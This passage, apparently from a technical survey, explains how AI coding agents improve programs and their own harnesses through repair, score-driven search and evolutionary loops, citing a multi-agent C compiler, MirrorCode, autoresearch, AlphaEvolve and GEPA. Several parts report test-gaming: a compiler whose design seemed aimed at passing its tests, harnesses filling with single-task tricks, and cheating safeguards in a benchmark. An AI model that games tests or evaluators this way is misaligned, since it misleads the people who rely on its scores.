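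Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared self-repair with fresh attempts in a study first released in 2023. According to *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), the study found that extra fresh attempts could do better than self-repair once the resources used for feedback were counted. The 2026 paper also notes that people who favour repair tend to assume several things at once, including that showing a model its failed code helps and that adding the test results helps further.

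*Try Again, Don't Look Back* tested those assumptions separately on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, which are very small by current standards. Some runs started afresh after each failure. Others showed the model its failed program with either real test feedback or a placebo. Scores were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points higher with real feedback than with the placebo at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Seeing the failed program did harm, with placebo runs scoring 6.1 points below fresh starts for the smallest model and 6.9 points below for the middle one. Also having the largest model write reflections raised its score by 0.8 points, again not a significant difference, and took two and a half times as much output.

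Larger models use the feedback better. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at each problem in HumanEval, the 164 short problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts. It solved at least as many problems for every model except one with 8 billion weights. The comparison is imperfect because the models always wrote their most probable program when repairing but sampled with some randomness when making fresh attempts. Still, the result fits with the placebo study, and together they suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before an error message is worth including.

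The difficulty of the problem matters as well as size. On competition problems, Zheng and colleagues found that several rounds of repair could do worse than repeated fresh attempts, because the models had often misunderstood the problem and error messages did not correct the misunderstanding. An agent can also combine the two approaches by repairing a promising program and starting again when it gets stuck, which is close to searching over many candidates.

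Starting again is impractical for a large program. If a program has 100 parts and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, a complete attempt has every part right about 0.6% of the time, so the agent would need around 170 attempts on average. If the tests identify the faulty parts, the agent can keep the 95 or so that work and rewrite about five. This assumes that fixing one part never breaks another, but in practice it often does.

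### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini (February 2026), describes a revision loop on a program of this kind. Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write, from scratch, a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000.

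The script that drove each agent was only a few lines long. It started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, saved the output to a log, and started another session whenever one ended. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The script had no stopping rule, but one agent accidentally stopped its own loop by killing the process that ran it.

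No agent was in charge of the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. For example, a file might be named after the part of the compiler that handles "if" statements. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on the state of the project and, when stuck on a bug, lists of fixes that had failed.

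Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and on what they printed. A model can hold only so much text at once, and thousands of lines of test output leave less room for the work. His tests therefore printed a few lines and put the details in a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a simple text search would find them. They also calculated the totals in advance. Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could see whether its last change had broken anything. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the tests.

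This worked well while there were many separate failures, because each agent could work on a different one. But the Linux kernel either worked or it didn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A compiler translates a kernel's many files one at a time, so his new test could compile most of them, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the test could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. When one of 64 files is bad, halving the suspect files each time finds it in six builds. Different agents drew different files and so found different bugs, which split one huge failure into many small ones. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files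 in a particular pair, and finding those required a further search over pairs.

GCC supplied working parts here, whereas in ordinary differential testing it would supply expected outputs. Any remaining fault therefore had to lie in the parts that Claude's compiler had translated.

Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks on every change and stricter rules to keep out those that broke existing code. Nobody judged the individual rounds, but a person watched for the agents' typical mistakes throughout and wrote new tests to catch them. Carlini thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

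The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and it could compile and run the game Doom. Earlier models had produced much weaker compilers. The one Carlini got with Claude Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

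There was also much that it could not do:

- Linux on ordinary PC processors needs a small piece of old-fashioned 16-bit code to start up. Claude's version came to over 60 kilobytes against a limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this step.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
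- It failed on some projects, so it could not simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- Even with all its optimisations switched on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with all of them switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these but did not fully succeed, because fixes and new features kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

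Lattner (2026), who had built Clang, another C compiler, reviewed the code that same month in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called Claude's compiler a milestone, comparable to what a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. His main criticism was that several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, where a human engineer would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite, and he thought the project's list of reported bugs supported this.

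That conclusion comes from reading the code, not from a measurement, but Carlini's results are consistent with it, since the compiler scored 99% on the test suites and failed on some real projects. The slowness of the compiled programs is less clearly due to a missing objective, because Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and had assigned one agent to work on the efficiency of its output. Some of the weaknesses probably come from the model and would shrink with a better one, even under the same tests.

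Lattner also saw nothing new in the design. He thinks AI coding works very well when success is measurable and much less well when someone has to invent an abstraction, because no test suite exists for an idea that does not exist yet.

### Rebuilding programs to match an original

Carlini's project was a single run with a person improving the tests along the way. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, measures the same kind of work under fixed conditions. In each task, an agent must write a new program that behaves identically to an existing one. The 25 existing programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, and software for cryptography and compression. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original any number of times, but it cannot see the original's source code or use the internet. It can score its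 program on the visible tests and keep revising.

Few objectives in software are this well specified. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including its error messages, so no one has to judge whether an answer is good enough. The agent can settle almost any question about the requirements by running the original. If the date parser were a MirrorCode task, the agent could discover the requirement that the programmer forgot to write down by entering "03/04/2026" and seeing which month came out, provided it thought to try a date with slashes. The tasks are also known to be possible, because a program that passes every test already exists.

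The C compiler had some of the same advantages. GCC was available for comparison, other people had already written large test suites, and whether a kernel starts up is a clear test. But "optimising compiler" and good code are looser requirements than an exact match, and Carlini and Lattner found the compiler weakest in those areas. MirrorCode avoids this difficulty by not scoring such qualities, so a slow, unreadable copy can still get full marks.

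Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests to catch programs that merely store the answers. It also scores each program in a separate environment without the original program, which prevents the agent from submitting one that just calls the original. When the researchers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Under MirrorCode's rules, a task is solved only if every test passes, so gotree remains unsolved, though Epoch AI reasonably treats the result as nearly perfect.

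The main doubt about such results is *contamination*. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training and may partly be remembering it. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several that showed none and failed on some that did, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for success, though Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have helped. The same doubt applies to Carlini's compiler. His agents had no internet access, but Lattner is sure that the model's training data included the code of GCC and of LLVM, the compiler framework he wrote about in earlier work, and he describes large parts of the result as in effect a translation into Rust. A loop that rebuilds familiar software well might do less well on software with no precedent, however good the tests are.

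When Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the benchmark in June, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Companies have released stronger models since. Epoch AI now maintains a leaderboard that uses different conditions, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the benchmark's paper. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and has agents rebuild each of the 15 medium and large ones in two languages, usually Go and the less common Ada. Each of the 30 tasks gets three runs, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per run. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved. Its largest tasks take even a machine a very long time, and one earlier run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

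## Searching over many candidates by score

Many objectives have no clear end point. An engineer can usually make a program a little faster or a model a little more accurate, but no error message shows which change would do it. An agent therefore has to try many changes and use the scores to choose which ones to build on. The three common procedures for this differ mainly in how many old candidates they keep.

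### Keeping a change only if the score improves

The simplest procedure keeps one candidate, the best so far:

1. Score the starting program.
2. Have the agent change the program, and score the result.
3. If the score improved, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
4. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

Computer scientists call this *hill climbing*. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (March 2026) is a small project in which an agent uses it overnight to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits only `train.py`, which defines and trains the model. It may not touch `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`. Each experiment trains a model for five minutes, not counting start-up, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night.

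Every experiment ends with one number, *validation bits per byte*, which measures how well the new model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the model gave a probability p to the token that actually came next, that token costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The score is the total cost divided by the size of the text:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token | the text before it) / (number of bytes in the text)

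Lower is better. Each of Karpathy's restrictions removes a reason why two scores might differ without one model being better than the other:

- With a fixed evaluation file, every model has to predict the same text. If the agent could edit that file, a lower score might only mean an easier text.
- With one editable file, any real difference between two scores comes from that file, and a person can read the change.
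- With a fixed time, a model can't win just by training for longer. A bigger model learns more from each passage but gets through fewer of them in five minutes, and the score reflects both effects.
- With a single metric, the agent never has to weigh a gain on one measure against a loss on another. Dividing by bytes also keeps the comparison fair between models with different vocabularies, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

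A faster machine does more training within the five-minute limit, so Karpathy warns that scores from different machines aren't comparable. The best recipe can also differ between machines. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) ran 613 experiments on a version of Karpathy's set-up. A recipe included as a poor control came last of four on one machine but second on another. The recipe that led after ten minutes lost to a larger model after an hour. In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026), he therefore tested twelve recipes in stages, from two minutes up to 12 hours, and dropped the weaker ones at each stage. This took 169 hours of processor time, whereas 12-hour runs of all nine recipes that had reached the repeated ten-minute tests would have taken 432.

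Logs from autoresearch show progress within the five-minute limit. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, one session lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773 in 89 experiments, and another lowered it from the same starting point to 0.9697 in 126. Improvements found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one, and the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. As adlrocha points out in *Auto-research*, skilled researchers had already tuned this code for months. The agent still found that they had left one part of the model without regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting.

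Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered a part of AutoML, which large companies have used for years. The loop is the same, but AutoML usually searches over options its designers have listed, while a language model can write code outside any such list. In a second round, which cut the training time further to 1.65 hours, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project, and the agent added new connections to the model's architecture as well as tuning settings.

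### Searching a tree of programs

Hill climbing rejects any change that makes the score worse, even if the change would have paid off after one more edit. It also forgets the programs it rejects. *AIDE* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that keeps all of them. AIDE works on machine learning problems such as predicting taxi fares from past trips, and arranges its programs in trees, with each program attached to the one it came from. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) gives its rules, with the settings used there:

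1. *Draft.* Write new programs from scratch until there are five.
2. After that, choose at random between debugging and improving.
3. *Debug.* Pick a broken program at random from the ends of the branches and try to fix it. A depth limit stops AIDE from repairing the same line of programs for ever.
4. *Improve.* Take a working program and change it. If no program works yet, write another draft.
5. Run the new program, and record its score or error message in the tree.
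6. After 30 programs, return the one with the best score.

*MLE-World* (2026), which builds on AIDE, describes AIDE as improving the best working program one change at a time. If AIDE made three changes at once and the score rose, nobody could tell which had helped.

The drafts give AIDE several starting points, and it can keep a broken program to repair later without displacing a good one. But because each improvement starts from the best-scoring program so far, most of the effort tends to go into one branch. The evaluation is also looser than Karpathy's, because each program sets aside part of the training data and computes its own score on it. A program that does this incorrectly can look better than it is. The final choice is graded on a hidden test set.

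### Evolving a population

An evolutionary search keeps many programs and builds on more than just the highest-scoring one. The idea comes from genetic programming, which edited programs at random and swapped parts between them. FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, replaced the random edits with edits by a language model. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model. Its evaluations can take hours, while FunSearch's were limited to 20 minutes.

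The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put the starting program and its score in the population.
2. Select a parent, favouring programs with high scores.
3. Show the parent to a language model, often with other good programs, and have it write a changed version.
4. Run the evaluator on the new version. Reject it if it is incorrect, and otherwise add it to the population with its score.
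5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the best program.

AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, but Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, give an exact selection rule for their open system of the same kind. When it is refining good programs, it sorts the population by score and selects the program in place r with probability

(1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

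where n is the size of the population. With four programs, the best becomes the parent 48% of the time and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. Part of the time CodeEvolve ignores the scores and picks any program with equal probability. It does this more often when progress stalls.

Without precautions, descendants of one good program would soon fill the population. AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve can both use two methods to prevent this. *Islands* are separate populations that evolve on their own and occasionally exchange good programs, so an approach that falls behind on one island may survive on another. *MAP-Elites* sorts programs into cells by features such as length or complexity, and keeps the best program in each cell. If the best short program scores 70, it stays available even if every long program scores 80, because it competes only with other short programs.

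For mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for an object rather than programs that construct one. Suppose the task is to find a network with as many links as possible and no triangles. AlphaEvolve writes a search program, which has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best network found so far. The evaluator scores the program by the best network it finds. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that examines millions of networks cheaply.

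In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. On one easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a search for faster code for encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The search started from code that experts had already optimised for Google's AI chips. The evaluator rejected any program that gave a wrong answer on its correctness tests and scored the others by their speed on real chips. Within 24 hours, using 100 chips, AlphaEvolve cut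 the time of one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest single gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats. Two other operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A programmer still reviews the best program before it goes into the library, because nobody has an automatic check that the old and new code always do the same thing.

Searching by score depends on the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe it as one of AlphaEvolve's two main components and say that choosing it well is critical to the quality of the results. They report that AlphaEvolve does best when the objective is a smooth score that can rise in small steps, that it sometimes struggles otherwise, and that it is not a general-purpose solver. Preparing a problem took them up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months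 working out what to ask for.

### How much the procedure matters

Evolutionary systems are complex, and much simpler methods often do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two such methods. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other samples a batch of programs, shows the model some that ran without errors, and samples again. Both use the scores only to pick the final program.

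On a budget of $20 per problem, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on six of nine mathematical problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The batch method also beat AIDE on six of ten machine learning competitions. These comparisons show that a good result from an evolutionary system is weak evidence that its evolutionary machinery helped. The samples are too limited to establish that the simple methods are better, since they are small and include one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem and only models from 2025.

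Other parts of the set-up made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Before running any search, Gideoni and colleagues restated that problem by hand so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they tested then reached 0.3482.

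In tests by Assumpção and colleagues under equal conditions, CodeEvolve beat two other evolutionary systems on six of nine problems, and removing parts of it made the results worse. The details of an evolutionary system can therefore matter, but these results don't settle whether to use evolution in the first place.

Plain coding agents, which decide for themselves what to change and test, have since become a serious alternative. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared four such agents with evolutionary systems. The task was to improve programs for problems such as finding the shortest route through thousands of cities. The final tests used problems the agents had not seen. The route problems in these tests had 21,000 to 48,000 cities, while those used during development had at most 19,000.

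In the cleanest comparison, a plain agent and OpenEvolve, an open system modelled on AlphaEvolve, used the same DeepSeek model. The agent did better on route-finding, where the starting program was more complex, and OpenEvolve did better on scheduling factory jobs. On a glass-cutting problem, OpenEvolve ended with the program it had started from. Lv and colleagues conclude that agents can match or beat the fixed procedures tested, which seems fair, though the results vary too much to support a general ranking. However, the agents' changes to the expert route-finding program improved it no more than simply adjusting one of its settings would have.

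The two approaches are also merging. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) puts agents that can run their own experiments inside an evolutionary search, and cites several other systems that mix the two. Such agents could remove some of the waste in evolutionary search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 evolutionary runs and found that nearly all of them kept adding back code they had deleted.

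Gains shrink as the search continues. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), OpenEvolve worked on a prediction task where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On held-out data, it reached 0.850 within ten evaluations and peaked at 0.862 after about a thousand. The study's highest score, 0.865, came from the luckiest of its evolutionary runs, which scored as low as 0.830.

### Selection from noise

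The best of many draws usually looks better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits to a training program and none of them has any effect. The scores still vary, because training involves chance, and suppose their standard deviation is 0.001. About half of the edits will look better than the original program, and the best will look about 0.0025 better. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n useless edits looks better by about

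- 1.5σ for n = 10
- 2.5σ for n = 100
- 3.2σ for n = 1,000

A lucky score does further harm in hill climbing because it becomes the score to beat. If the record is 0.0025 too good, an edit with a real gain of 0.001 will beat it only about 7% of the time. The loop could measure the current program again before each comparison, but then it would accept about half of the useless edits and some slightly harmful ones. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that kept accepting small, noisy gains. In one run, the four accepted changes had measured gains of 8, 5, 8 and 10 percentage points, but the total improvement was only 10 points. In another, the gains peaked at the third change, and the final system was only one point better than the original.

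The figure of 0.001 is realistic for this kind of training. When Chavarro Polania repeated ten-minute runs with the same random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events, the standard deviations were between 0.0001 and 0.0007. With different seeds, his results for the best recipe imply a standard deviation of about 0.0025. An edit probably disturbs a run about as much as a new seed does. At that level of noise, the best of 126 useless edits would look about 0.0065 better, so luck can't explain most of the 0.028 that autoresearch gained in 126 experiments, though it could easily explain some of the smaller steps. Two changes from an earlier session failed to help in a later one, and one of them was a new random seed, which could only have helped by chance.

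Averaging r runs of each edit lowers the standard deviation to σ/√r, so four runs per edit would halve the apparent gain of the best useless edit, from 0.0025 to 0.00125. But testing 100 edits would then take 400 runs, or four nights instead of one.

Repeating only the promising candidates takes fewer runs than repeating them all. The loop could run all 100 edits once, then run the top five four more times each, for a total of 120 runs. If all five are useless, the best of the new averages will look only about 0.0006 better. The loop must leave the first scores out of these averages, since it chose the five edits because those scores were lucky.

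Requiring a minimum improvement also helps, because the loop then ignores gains that noise could easily produce. Suppose the original program's score is known precisely and the standard deviation of a single run's score, σ, is 0.001. If the loop accepts only gains above 0.003, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of 100 useless edits gets through. But with only one run per edit, this threshold also rejects many real gains, and an edit with a real gain of 0.002 gets through only 16% of the time. Averaging four runs per edit allows a threshold of 0.0015 with the same 13% risk, and the edit with the real gain then gets through 84% of the time.

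Gideoni and colleagues tested search methods without these precautions. The methods designed harnesses for a small model that answered competition math questions, and the researchers scored each harness on three passes through a small set of questions. Every method picked a harness that did worse on new questions than a majority vote among the model's answers. The chosen harnesses' scores also fell when the researchers ran them ten times on the original questions, so much of their apparent advantage had been luck. Once the researchers retested the top candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling found a harness about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

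Repeated runs can't rule out an edit that scores well because it happens to suit the validation text, and a loop that runs hundreds of experiments on the same text will find such edits. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) measured how much of a gain carried over to separate audit metrics. With random search, 74% to 81% of the gain carried over. With a plain autoresearch loop, which builds each edit on earlier ones that scored well, 33% to 52% carried over on the individual metrics.

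## Improving the agent's own prompts and surrounding code

A loop can also search over versions of the agent's prompts and surrounding code while the model stays fixed. The result is useful to the extent that the gain carries over to tasks that weren't used in the search.

### One round of the loop

Most of these systems share the same basic steps:

1. Run the agent with its current harness on a set of tasks, and save the score and trajectory of each attempt.
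2. Give these records to a second agent, the *proposer*, which looks for the causes of failures and edits the harness.
3. Run the agent with the edited harness, on the same tasks or on others, and score it.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved. Otherwise undo it.
5. When the budget runs out, measure the final harness on tasks that played no part in the search.

Suppose a coding agent fails 12 of 50 tasks, and the trajectories show that in five of them it stopped without running its program. The proposer could add an instruction to run the program before stopping. It could also change the control code so that the session can't end until the program has run, which would work even if the model overlooked the instruction.

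Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the aim of the search as

H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)], with x ~ X and τ ~ p_M(H, x)

Here x is a task drawn from X, the range of tasks the agent will face, and τ is the trajectory the fixed model M produces on x inside harness H. E[r(τ, x)] is the average score J(M, H) from the first section, and "arg max" gives the harness that makes this score highest.

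A loop can only estimate the average, from perhaps 50 or 100 tasks with one or two runs each, so a harness can score best by luck or because it suits those particular tasks. Scoring each candidate also takes a lot of compute, because an agent has to run from start to finish on every task. Harness searches therefore tend to test dozens of candidates, while AlphaEvolve can test thousands, and they need to get more information from each one.

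### Rewriting prompts from written feedback

The early methods edited only prompts. TextGrad borrowed an idea from neural network training, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. A language model works backwards from a bad output and criticizes each piece of text that contributed to it, and these criticisms guide the next edits. Each round of edits starts from the best version so far.

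Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that keeps a pool of candidates instead. It works on systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call:

1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompts on the selection set.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool.
3. Run it on a few tasks from the feedback set. Record the trajectories, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items.
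4. Have a language model read all this and rewrite one of the prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same few tasks. If its average score is no better, discard it. Otherwise score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

GEPA's distinctive feature is its rule for step 2. Suppose candidate A solves the first three of four selection tasks and candidate B solves only the fourth. Hill climbing would drop B, even though B's prompt may contain a lesson that A's lacks. GEPA keeps every candidate that has the best score on at least one task, unless another candidate does at least as well on all tasks and better on some. It then picks one of these at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the best score, so it would pick A three times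 as often as B. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best candidate.

One of the systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version is a page long. It tells the model to search for what the first search missed and not to rephrase the question. It also gives examples, such as searching for the wider region when the question is about that region but the summary has the population of a small parish.

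Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO, which trains the model's weights, reached 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, compared with between about 1,800 and 7,100 for GEPA. GRPO still did better on a set of competition mathematics problems. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad reached 59.1. Both models are weak by current standards, so these figures are better evidence about the methods than about how much today's agents could gain.

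GEPA improves whatever the score measures. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found an instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's success on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The instruction still described the task correctly but mixed in trivia about honey and dolphins, and the model ended most answers with the words "final answer" instead of a number.

### What full trajectories add to scores

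GEPA's language model sees feedback from a few attempts, while the proposer in Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues released in March 2026, can read the code, scores and trajectories of every earlier candidate. The proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, that works in a folder containing these records. One evaluation can add up to 10 million tokens to the folder, far more than a model can read at once, so the proposer searches the files and opens those that look relevant. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

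The loop around the proposer has no rule for choosing a parent, and the proposer may change one line or rewrite the whole harness. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

Lee and colleagues measured what the trajectories contribute by withholding them. The task was to build a harness that sorts texts into categories, such as matching a description of symptoms to a disease. In all three conditions the proposer could read the earlier candidates' code and scores:

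| What else the proposer saw | Median accuracy of candidates | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median candidate with full trajectories beat the best one from either of the other conditions. Summaries barely helped. A harness's decision about what to store may cause a failure many steps later, and a summary can easily leave out the detail that connects the two.

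In one search, the proposer used this evidence to investigate why its first two candidates had scored worse than before. Each combined a repair to the control code with a rewritten prompt. The proposer noticed that they shared the prompt change and tested the repairs without it. It later switched to a safer edit that only added to the harness, and this produced the best harness of the search.

The accuracies in the table come from the tasks used in the search. On held-out texts, the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. It also did better on nine new datasets, averaging 73.1% against 70.2%. A harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models on 200 new olympiad-level mathematics problems by 4.7 points, although an ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4.

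The result on Terminal-Bench 2 is weaker evidence. The benchmark has 89 difficult command-line tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 to search for a better harness and to test it. With Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4%, while the better of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from passed 74.7%, a difference of between one and two tasks. The researchers checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can't detect a general-looking rule that happens to suit these 89.

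### Edits that come with predictions

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the proposer to predict what each edit will do. The harness being improved starts with one tool, which runs commands. Its parts are in separate files, so the loop can undo one edit without losing the others.

In each round the agent attempts every Terminal-Bench 2 task twice. A debugging agent condenses the trajectories into a report per task and a short overview, and the full trajectories remain available. The proposer then edits the harness. For each edit, it records the failures that prompted the change, their causes, the tasks that should now pass and those that might break. After the next round, the loop compares the predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work. The proposer cannot change the evaluator, the choice of model or the model's settings.

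About a third of the tasks that the proposer expected to fix started passing, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting which tasks its edits would break, catching only 11% of them, compared with 5% for random guesses.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, with GPT-5.4 in every role. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues then added each new part to the original harness by itself. The stored lessons raised the success rate to 75.3%, the tools to 73.0%, and the *middleware* (code that runs before or after the model's actions) to 71.9%. The rewritten main prompt lowered it to 67.4%.

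Small differences among these figures may be noise. At a success rate of 70% over 178 attempts, the score can have a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points from chance alone. The best of ten harnesses with no real effect would then appear about five points better. The noise is probably smaller than this, because the agent consistently passes or consistently fails many of the tasks. Luck can't explain the whole gain, because the new harness also scored 2.3 to 10.1 points higher in fresh runs with each of five other models or settings.

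However, those runs used the same 89 tasks. On the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, the harness raised success only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks, though it used 12% fewer tokens. Most of the improvement in success therefore seems specific to the kind of work in Terminal-Bench 2.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Liu, 2026), a blog post about the same project, describes how earlier versions went wrong. The first used only 30 hard tasks. The number solved fluctuated between 16 and 20 for ten rounds with no upward trend, and the harness filled up with tricks for single tasks, such as a fast method for Fibonacci numbers. With all 89 tasks, a trick for one task raised the overall score less, and the obvious tricks disappeared. But the developers had told the proposer which parts of a harness to prefer, and it made 78% of its edits to the middleware, while the score stalled at 75.3%.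 The final version dropped that advice and ran each task twice, so that when the same agent passed once and failed once, the proposer could compare the two trajectories.

Testing on tasks that were not used in the search gives a fairer measure of such gains. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve a minimal harness, using 160 tasks for the search and 448 others for the final score. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 45.8, compared with 47.5 for a harness built by people.

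About 13 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point gain came from questions that require searching for information, where the minimal harness was very poor and good ways of browsing the web helped a lot. The model gained only 3.2 points on office work, and two of the nine models made the harness slightly worse. The models also tended to find a good design early and then spoil it with later changes. The total gain is larger than it would be on an ordinary set of tasks, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses score higher.

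### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the loop to an agent whose own job is to run a loop. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, started with a simplified version of AIDE, the agent that arranges its programs in a tree. The work has two nested levels:

- In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program for one task until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It sees a public score for each program it tries, and at the end it submits one of them.
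- In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new agent then works on a whole set of tasks, and the outer loop keeps it only if its grade beats the best so far.

The tasks come from machine learning, from contest problems that reward better algorithms, and from the improvement of other agents' harnesses. The grade of agent a over T tasks is

g(a) = (1/T) × the sum over tasks t of r_priv(x̂ₜ)

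where x̂ₜ is the program it submitted for task t and r_priv is a private score, computed on data that the research agent never saw. The split between public and private scores stops the outer loop from rewarding agents that merely fit the public data. In about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected, the new agent had beaten the current best on public scores but not on private ones. The fixed budget also means that an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more.

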